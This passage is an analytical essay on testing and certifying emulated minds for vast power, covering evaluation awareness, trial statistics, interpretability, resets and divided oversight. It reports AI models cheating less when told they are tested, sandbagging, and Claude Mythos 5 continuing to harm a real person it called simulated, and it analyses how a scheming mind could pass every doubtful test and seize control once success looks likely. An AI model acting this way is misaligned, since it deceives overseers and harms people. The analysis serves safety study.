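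Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine such a programme. A company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It often tricks her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. It also tests her after betrayal and bereavement, and gives groups of her copies apparent opportunities to overthrow humanity. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Because the tests are also used to train her, her eventual clean record is weaker evidence of how she would act with real power.

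### Whether the mind believes the test

A test that gives an emulation simulated power is informative only if the emulation acts as it would with real power. But a test has to be harmless, and real power over people is not, so a clever emulation can look for signs that its power is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two suspicions that distort results in opposite directions. A mind that thinks someone is judging its character may behave better than it otherwise would, so the test understates the danger. If it thinks only that its surroundings are simulated, it may behave worse, and the test then overstates the danger.

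Today's AI models provide some evidence of the first distortion. According to Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's 2025 tests because it had realised that they were tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment on a single task very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic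 published little about whether those choices became better or worse.

A copy may behave worse in a test than it would in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did less well in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its performance in opposite directions. An emulation given simulated power might similarly work its simulated subjects harder than it would work real people if it mistook the exercise for a test of economic skill.

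It is more dangerous for a mind to mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and described that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the situation and added up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the person was a real outsider. When they asked the model directly, it said more often as the evidence grew that continuing would harm a real person. It still continued in every run they observed, even with all sixteen pieces of evidence. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's students showed a similar gap between what people say they would do and what they do.

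Anthropic has investigated similar incidents of its own and suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Its pre-release tests had not predicted misconduct this serious.

An emulation that knew about Shulman's proposal would have a better reason to assume the same. Suppose testers plan 10,000 staged reigns and one real one, and the emulation can't tell them apart. Whenever it finds itself ruling the world, it should put the chance that its subjects are real at 1 in 10,001. This doubt might keep it careful even after the tests end, because it would think somebody was probably watching. Bradley and Saad mention that developers could maintain such doubt on purpose. But if the doubt makes the emulation careless, because it thinks it is probably hurting nobody, each additional test makes the real reign more dangerous.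 Some doubt seems hard to remove from current models. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described real use still put the probability that they were being tested at 15 to 55%.

### Making the staging better

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model under test to make that model's tests more realistic. A simulator drafts several versions of each step in a scenario, a second instance of the model criticises them, and the simulator continues with the version that looks most like real use. The model then compares the finished test with a record of real use and picks the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time. The share of comparisons in which it picked the test rose from 10% to 26%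 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so the tests improved but remained easy to recognise.

The more realistic tests also drew out different misconduct. Sonnet 4.6 refused the openly harmful requests found in cruder scenarios, but more often went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually. A copy of an emulation could serve as the critic in the same way, and would know better than anyone what the emulation finds suspicious.

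OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* avoids having to invent much of its test material by starting from real conversations between users and an earlier model. Testers have no similar records of how a model or person behaves when ruling the world, because nobody has ever done so.

Perfect realism may not be necessary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tasks are so momentous that a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it was given them. If the suspicion is just as strong in real use, the test still represents real use fairly well. But a ruler can keep looking for evidence of whether its situation is real. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argues that a mind can estimate the resources needed to stage a scene, even if it finds no flaw in it, and conclude that the scene is real if no tester could have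 that much. Faking eight billion people, with their letters, quarrels and scientific discoveries, would take enormous resources.

A mind with bad intentions could also wait until it was sure it wasn't being tested. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* emphasises the ability to recognise when a situation is real, which matters even if the mind can rarely do it. Such a mind can treat every doubtful situation as a test and pass them all. If it is certain that one decision in 10,000 is real, and it makes a million decisions a year, it has a hundred safe chances a year to betray its makers. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that testers should plan for such conduct. An emulation of a decent person is less likely to start out scheming than an unfamiliar AI, but testers can't assume it is decent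 when they interpret the results, because the tests are supposed to establish that.

### Three hundred billion clean decisions

Suppose now that the emulation takes every staged situation for real. Testers still have to decide how many clean results they need. If each decision independently has a chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing n clean ones, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out is the solution of

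(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 trials without a failure shows that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a run of 3,000 shows that it is below about 0.1%.

The table gives the number of clean trials needed to keep the expected number of disasters below 0.01 per calendar year, or one a century. It is based on a ruler who makes 1,000 weighty decisions in a subjective year, or about three a day.

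| How the emulation runs | Weighty decisions per calendar year | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at human speed | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| One copy at 1,000 times human speed | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

The original person's life falls far short of these numbers. Fifty blameless adult years at the same rate would give 50,000 clean decisions, which would put an upper bound of 0.006% on the failure rate. At a billion decisions a year, that bound allows up to 60,000 disasters annually. The true rate may well be zero, but the record can't rule out the higher figure.

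Enough computing power could supply the trials. Three hundred billion decisions take 300 million subjective years, which 300,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed would live through in one calendar year. Emma spends about ten billion subjective years in a single stage of her testing. Somebody also has to judge whether each decision was clean. A person who spent ten minutes on each would get through about 12,000 in a working year, so judging them all in a year would take 25 million people. Automated judges would be faster, but if they were copies of the emulation, they would miss whatever it misses.

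All the trials must also come from the right conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) counts a self-driving car's good record on old roads as evidence about new ones only by adding an assumption that the car is probably no worse there. In its example, the car has completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car only from 84% to about 90%, and more would hardly help, because the starting assumptions limit how far confidence can rise. The new setting in the example also had fewer hazards than the old one, which testers could not claim when moving an emulation from a simulated village to the real world.

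### Copies fail together

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials on copies are not. Two copies that start from the same saved state and meet the same events will do the same thing, apart from any randomness in the software, so the second trial adds no information. Varying the events helps only if the variations include whatever would make this mind fail.

Suppose testers reach their 300 billion trials by writing 10,000 kinds of scenario and running each one 30 million times with small changes. If the copies all react alike to scenarios of the same kind, the testers have learned only that none of the 10,000 kinds leads to disaster. Even if those kinds are a fair sample, the bound is 3/10,000, so about one kind of situation in 3,300 could still cause a disaster every time it arose.

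The copies' failures would also coincide. If 1,000 unrelated officials each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of abusing their office in a particular crisis, on average one of them will, and the others can stop that person. If the officials are instead copies that react identically, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them does and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do at once. The expected number of offenders is one in both cases, but when all the copies offend, no honest official is left to stop them.

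One advantage of testing identical copies is that the trials are run on the same mind that needs to be certified. Observing other people, even 300 billion times, would leave open whether this person is an exception.

### Raising power in steps

Testers could also give the emulation real power a little at a time. Aviation offers a precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that one type of aircraft might make 100 million to a billion flights, but only 1,000 test flights before certification. It argues that regulators at first need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those flights go well, they support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for self-driving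 cars, called confidence bootstrapping, which limits the risk early on while evidence from safe operation builds up.

An emulation could likewise begin as one copy at human speed with authority over a small office, and receive more power only after a clean period at each level. This does less to prevent a first disaster than one might expect. Suppose the testers start with no idea of the failure rate, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, and suppose the rate stays the same at every level. After r clean decisions, the chance that the next m are clean too is

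(r + 1) / (r + m + 1)

After a million decisions without a disaster, there is only an even chance that the next million will also be free of disasters. The chance of reaching a billion without one is about 0.1%. Splitting the increase into a thousand steps doesn't change that figure, because the intermediate terms cancel when the chances for each step are multiplied together.

The steps change how much power the emulation holds when the first disaster happens. If it happens early, other people can limit the damage and look for the cause. Aircraft makers start with much better odds than these because they have other reasons to believe their software has no faults. For an emulation, the certificate of character would have to provide those reasons.

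Raising a copy's power in steps is more useful if its conduct changes smoothly with power and testers can see how much margin remains before it gives in to temptation. Good decisions alone don't show this margin, since a leader in Bendahan and colleagues' model behaves perfectly until just before the collapse. Testers could measure it at each level of power by offering a copy larger and larger temptations in a simulation and recording where it gave in. In that model, doubling the gain from misconduct would expose a leader who was already close to collapse.

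Let m now be the margin that these temptations reveal, and L the most that it can fall with each doubling of power. The next step is safe if it covers fewer than

m / L

doublings. With a margin of 5 and an L of 0.5, testers could allow a step of up to nine doublings. If they allowed eight and then found that the margin had dropped to 1, the next step would have to be shorter than two. The steps shrink along with the margin, so the process stalls before the emulation reaches the point of giving in. Going from three followers to eight billion takes about 31 doublings, which leaves room for many measurements.

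The weak point is L, the limit on how fast the margin falls. It is still an assumption, because results from earlier steps can't rule out a faster fall in the next one.

### The step beyond correction

At one level of power, a sudden change is quite likely. Up to that level, other people can overrule the emulation or take its powers away, and beyond it they can't. Consider an emulation that secretly wants to rule for good. If it tries to seize control, it succeeds with probability P and gains G, and otherwise it loses C. The attempt is worthwhile if P · G is greater than (1 − P) · C, which means that

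P > C / (G + C)

If losing would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the emulation waits until P, its chance of winning, is above 90%. Until then it behaves exactly like an emulation with no such wish. Its conduct then changes all at once, even if P rises smoothly as it gains power, so increasing its power in shorter steps would not expose it beforehand.

This could happen even if the emulation sincerely meant to serve people, because it might have relied on their objections to notice its own mistakes. Neither the emulation nor its testers would discover this reliance while those objections could still constrain it.

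Below the threshold, testers can learn from a failure and try again. Above it, they may have no second attempt, so the most important step would have no precedent. Testers can stage that step in simulation, where a seizure of power harms nobody, but this is the scenario that a suspicious copy has the most reason to examine before acting, and it may take the most resources to stage convincingly. Simulated tests therefore work best for small powers, which testers could also grant in reality, and worst for powers too dangerous to grant as a trial.

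Overseers might not notice when the emulation passed the threshold, because a fast emulation would have years of subjective time between weekly reviews to gather influence. They could decide never to let it get close, but that would limit its power without establishing anything about its character.

### What the copies would go through

If emulations can suffer, these trials may also harm the copies being tested. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers plausibly wrong her, including deceiving her, making her suffer and destroying copies who are distinct persons. They even object to raising her abilities gradually, because her makers hold her back for reasons that don't benefit her. They argue that giving some copies pleasant lives would not make up for these wrongs, because a benefit to one person doesn't repair a wrong to another.

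Shulman suggests that copies could consent to deletion. Some people think that losing a copy made the night before would be no worse than forgetting an evening, and a candidate who sincerely believed this might agree to the deletion of thousands of copies. Consent of this kind answers the objection to deletion better than the objection to suffering. It also makes the tests less realistic, because a candidate who has agreed to thousands of simulated reigns will remember agreeing unless the testers erase the memory, which is another of the wrongs on the list.

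The simulated subjects may also matter morally. A suspicious ruler would accept them as real only if they behaved very much like people, and emulations might be the surest way to achieve that. If the candidate then ruled cruelly, the test could make those emulations suffer.

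## Safeguards that do not depend on forecasting character

If testers can't predict how a mind would act with vast power and can't safely test it, their remaining options are to examine its workings directly or to keep its conditions close to those in which they have already observed it. Each safeguard rests on its own assumption, and it helps only if that assumption still holds when conditions change or if the safeguard prevents the change.

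### Reading motives from the inside

The operator of an emulation could record what every simulated neuron does, which no scanner can do for a living brain. But *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, raises the possibility that the first emulation will reproduce the brain's low-level functions without its makers understanding much about how those functions produce thought. They would then have a complete record of the emulation's activity but little idea which parts of it corresponded to a trait such as kindness.

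Researchers who study language models face the same difficulty and have made some progress. Nanda credits Anthropic's interpretability researchers with the research on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which its good conduct had hidden. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on one value at a time, using two methods, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to 66 values. They then looked for a way to predict these side effects before training. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of .05. The similarity of the values in the model's internal activity predicted them much better, at .45. One way to measure that activity is to record it while the model gives answers that support a value, record it again while the model gives answers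 that oppose the value, and take the difference. No measure of similarity could have done better than about .89, because training on one value can affect a second more strongly than training on the second affects the first.

Some evidence points to the same advantage in people. *Individual differences in (dis)honesty are represented in the brain's functional connectivity* (Speer, Boksem and Smidts, 2021) found that brain measurements contributed more than questionnaires to predicting how much participants cheated.

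Liu and colleagues' method would be useful in moral enhancement, where an operator wants to know whether an edit that increases patience will disturb honesty. It does not forecast how a finished mind will act in new conditions. For inspection to support a certificate, testers would need to find a pattern in the brain model that distinguishes concern for others from a wish for approval. The pattern would have to mean the same thing in the brain being tested as in the brains they learned it from, and still mean it once the emulation had vast power.

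The same pattern of brain activity may not mean the same thing in everyone. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* describes an experiment on a frontal brain region that helps people suppress a response. More activity there went with less cheating among habitual cheaters but more cheating among people who were usually honest, apparently because each group was overriding its own habit. A tester who applied the cheaters' rule to an honest candidate would mistake a sign of cheating for a sign of honesty. An enhancement that made a cheater honest might also reverse what the activity meant in that person.

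A deception detector can become less reliable when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a detector to the internal activity of a small language model, using cases in which the model played a role. They scored the detector by how often it rated a deceptive answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two kinds of insider trading scenario, and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Detectors fitted to the new cases scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activity did contain the information needed to detect deception. Like the CoinRun agent, which had learned a proxy for the coin, the first detector had learned a proxy for deception.

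Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe 100 components of the activity and pick out those that seemed to represent deception in general. Using the 19 components it chose consistently raised the score on the harder insider-trading cases from 0.71 to 0.88, but on sandbagging only from 0.61 to 0.66. This is discouraging for a certifier, because interpreting the components helped least on the cases that differed most from the old ones.

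Staged tests could supply some of the missing examples. If a copy seizes power in a simulated reign, testers can use the recording to find what preceded the decision, then look for it in other copies. If a candidate never fails, testers have nothing to compare. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines how future institutions could keep their goals stable, suggests that such tools might also change a mind's beliefs directly, so that testers could see what it does when it is convinced it isn't being tested. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of staged tests, but nobody knows how to edit one belief without disturbing the rest.

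*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, judges one recent tool for current models good enough to suggest hypotheses in safety audits if someone checks them by independent means. The same standard seems right for an emulation. A worrying reading would be a good reason to withhold power, but granting it would require more than a clean reading.

### Returning to a saved state

Shulman proposed that copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience has changed their values, so that fresh copies from the same saved state can replace them. This deals with the long-run drift of traits, because at Conley's rate of change a copy's traits would still correlate at .998 with their starting point after one subjective month. At 1,000 times human speed, that month lasts 44 minutes, so about 12,000 copies would hold the office in turn during a calendar year.

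Resets do not stop a mind from abusing power as soon as it has it. Every fresh copy is made from a state saved before the mind held power, and many leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment took extra money in the only decision they made. If the saved mind would abuse its office within an hour, monthly resets would produce 12,000 abusers instead of one. Resets help more once a few hundred copies have served without harm. The next copy is the same mind entering the same office, so its predecessors' record is far more relevant to its conduct than the original person's life was, at least until the outside world changes.

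Replacing a mind with a fresh copy loses much of what it has learned. The new copy has to find out everything that has happened since the scan, and if this takes a week, monthly resets use up nearly a quarter of its time. It also lacks the lessons its predecessors learned from their mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that constantly resetting every mind is incompatible with competence. It proposes that experienced minds do most of the work while less experienced copies supervise them, and that the institution start a fresh copy whenever a decision is novel or the stakes are high.

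Whoever briefs the fresh copy could then steer its judgement. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare conclusions or vote, but voting reduces only random errors. If eleven copies each have an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 decisions. But if the briefing contains a bad argument that the saved mind finds irresistible, all eleven will accept it.

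*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a gentler arrangement in which earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. This allows some learning. But the earlier states have less experience, and they might veto a real moral improvement because they had not learned the reasons for it.

Frequent resets would also raise "severe ethical problems" for human minds, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. Shulman proposed consent as the answer, but he and Bostrom later warned that consent is not a reliable safeguard if somebody has engineered it, or if an unusually compliant person can be copied into an enormous exploited class. *Digital Minds* suggests that creating sophisticated minds merely to serve people might be a moral tragedy, even if those minds consented enthusiastically.

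Consent to a reset also has a practical weakness, because the saved mind gives it but a later copy has to honour it. A copy whose values have changed has the most reason to refuse, so resets work only while other people still have the power to carry them out against the emulation's will.

### Stopping when conditions are unfamiliar

A mind could help keep itself within tested conditions by noticing when it has left them and then stopping or asking for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* builds a research agenda for AI around this idea. He imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. Its training does not settle whether breaking the vase would be bad, so it should ask.

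Deferring requires less of a candidate than judging well in conditions nobody has met. The candidate only has to notice that conditions are new and be willing to hand over the decision. But it must still do both once it has vast power and speed, so its disposition to defer must also carry over from human scale.

Detecting unfamiliar situations is harder than it may seem. Plaut and his collaborators returned to CoinRun, moved the coin, and let the agent hand control to a mentor who knew the real goal. Some sophisticated methods for detecting novelty did no better than asking for help at random. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when no move was clearly the best. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was likely to have asked if it had gone a long time without finishing. Plaut points out that the second method works only because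 running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

Moving the coin changes the picture on the screen only slightly, and an emulation could likewise gain vast power through small changes. If its power grew by 1% a week, each week would feel much like the last, but after ten years it would have more than 170 times as much as it started with.

The evidence on willingness to stop is more encouraging. In another of Plaut's projects, researchers told 12 language models exactly when to quit a risky task. Over 144 simulated tasks, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was allowed raised safety by 0.17. Plaut cautions that the reminder to be careful, rather than the option of quitting, may have caused the improvement. The models also gave up only the task, whereas a ruler who stops gives up control. A model may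 also recognise a problem and still not stop, as when Claude Mythos 5 carried on despite growing evidence that its target was a real person.

Speed would weaken some of the ordinary reasons for consulting other people. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, a ten-minute wait for an answer would last a week. Someone who has always consulted others because it was quick and they often knew better may stop when neither is true. The operator could remove the delay by pausing the emulation until the answer arrived. Convincing the emulation that the answer was worth having would be harder, although Anthropic's success in teaching models reasons as well as behaviour suggests starting by explaining why it should defer.

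Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims would avoid asking. He proposes designing agents to be uncertain about their own objective, so that they have something to gain from a reply. But an emulated person already has convictions, and may feel surer of them after a few centuries of reflection.

It would be safer not to let the emulation judge what counts as novel. An observer who knows only that something will change can't predict what a mind will do, so the stopping rule should specify conditions that an outsider can measure.

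### Power that others can take back

Limits on power and speed prevent the change in conditions, so they don't have to survive it. An emulation that cannot act alone, serves short terms and works at a pace people can follow remains fairly close to human scale, where there is evidence about how people behave. This approach relies on everyone else remaining able to enforce the limits, rather than on a forecast of the emulation's character.

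The speed of human review can set a limit on how fast an emulation runs. Suppose the emulation makes 1,000 important decisions per subjective year, a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, and each decision must be approved before the emulation makes the next. Reviewers working in shifts around the clock could approve 52,560 decisions a year, so the emulation could run at no more than about 53 times human speed on average. Hiring more reviewers would not raise this limit, because the decisions have to be reviewed one at a time.

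Even at that speed, it would live through 53 years in every calendar year, so terms of office should end after a stated amount of subjective time.

Dividing power means that one bad decision-maker is not enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several parties in society jointly control any autonomous police or military force. How much this helps depends on whether the parties would go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose n of them must all agree before anyone can use a dangerous power. Let q be the chance that any one of them would back an abuse for reasons of their own, and s the chance that a shared flaw would lead them all to do so. The chance of abuse is then

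s + (1 − s) · qⁿ

If three parties each have a 1% chance of failing and share no flaw, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. A 0.1% chance of a shared flaw that makes them all fail raises this to about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth party with the same flaw makes almost no difference.

Overseers copied from the emulation they oversee would share its flaws. Bostrom and Shulman also note that an attacker could experiment on one copy to find a psychological weakness, then exploit it in all the others. Shulman proposes forming monitoring teams from different lineages, so that members are copies of different originals. Each member would have an independent way to alert the public. Messages would be short and public, to prevent secret codes, and the monitors would regularly return to saved states.

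Different lineages would still share general human weaknesses. The participants in the television studio were all different people, and four-fifths of them went to the end. A more convincing reply is that the conditions an overseer works under matter as well as its ancestry. Someone who can only refuse permission, for a fixed term and at ordinary speed, does not hold vast power, so the record of how people behave in ordinary offices applies to that person but not to the emulation. The emulation might still deceive or persuade such an overseer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people deal with extremely persuasive minds only through special interfaces or with the help of guardian AIs.

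Hanson thinks the concern with values is largely misplaced. *Superintelligence 22* quotes him as saying that people choosing a country to retire to care whether its inhabitants will respect their property, not how those inhabitants answer surveys about values. He thinks we should want capable, law-abiding robots, and that even vastly superior ones would leave us in peace if they relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. This is a good argument for having many independent minds of similar strength, since they would need a law to settle their disputes, whereas a single emulation and its like-minded copies might not.

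### A certificate with stated bounds

Regulators approve an aircraft only for a range of speeds and loads, and require engineers to show it can withstand more than it will meet in service. The structure of an airliner, for example, has to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in use. A pilot who keeps within the limits therefore relies on interpolation. Some limits apply to combinations, so a pilot may fly fast or move the controls fully, but not both at once.

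A certificate of character could take the same form, with a bound on each of the six conditions that separate a powerful emulation's life from an ordinary one. The bounds in this table are invented.

| Condition | Example of a bound |
|---|---|
| Power over others | Decisions that affect at most 10,000 people and that others can reverse within a month |
| Speed | At most 20 times human speed, with a pause during each review |
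| Copying | At most five copies at once, none of which reviews another |
| Length of life | Two subjective years since the last full set of tests |
| Equals | Daily work with people or emulations of other lineages who can overrule it |
| Penalties and outside checks | Courts and operators who can stop it without its help |

Tests would have to establish the real bounds by going somewhat beyond each one, separately and together. The certificate would not apply outside those bounds.

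Liaw and Plaut have proved that an agent that stays within bounds of this sort, with no mentor to ask, can keep the harm from its mistakes tolerable, provided that a slight change in conditions never makes results suddenly much worse. The agent acts in conditions close to those it knows until it has enough evidence that acting there is harmful, and takes a safe fallback action in conditions too far from them. A sudden drop is most likely at the point where other people can no longer correct an emulation, so that point should lie well outside the certificate's bounds.

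Bounds could also cover what the emulation reads and hears. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if an argument reliably changed the values of test copies, a cautious institution could use weaker AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from other copies. This would block sound arguments that the emulation's principles were wrong as well as persuasive nonsense, and an extreme version would stop philosophy altogether.

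Unlike an aeroplane, an emulation might want to leave its approved range. People who don't depend on it would therefore have to control its processors, its clock and its connections to the outside world.

### Competitors who accept wider bounds

Tight bounds limit productivity, so a rival who ignores them may get ahead. Shulman thought that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks. If two such economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five, the first will be about six times as large as the other after a year. He expected such competition to force the widespread adoption of changes that raised productivity at some risk to the emulations' sanity or values. Plaut likewise expects commercial pressure to lead companies to deploy agents that nobody can adequately supervise.

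The natural reply is for rivals to agree on common limits. Limits on speed and copying suit an agreement much better than standards of character, because inspectors can count processors and measure their computing. Shulman's mixed monitoring teams could do the inspecting. Bostrom and Shulman add that an emulated inspector could search private hardware, report only whether it had found a violation, and then discard its memories to protect legitimate secrets.

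An enforcer strong enough to overrule every rival would itself hold vast power. It would be less dangerous if it could only stop activities, not direct them, and if several lineages and ordinary governments had to agree before it acted. Its founders would also be wise to keep the arrangement reversible, since Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to undo them. Without any agreement, the bounds will probably widen faster than the evidence supports, and anyone who stays within the tested range will have to accept falling behind.
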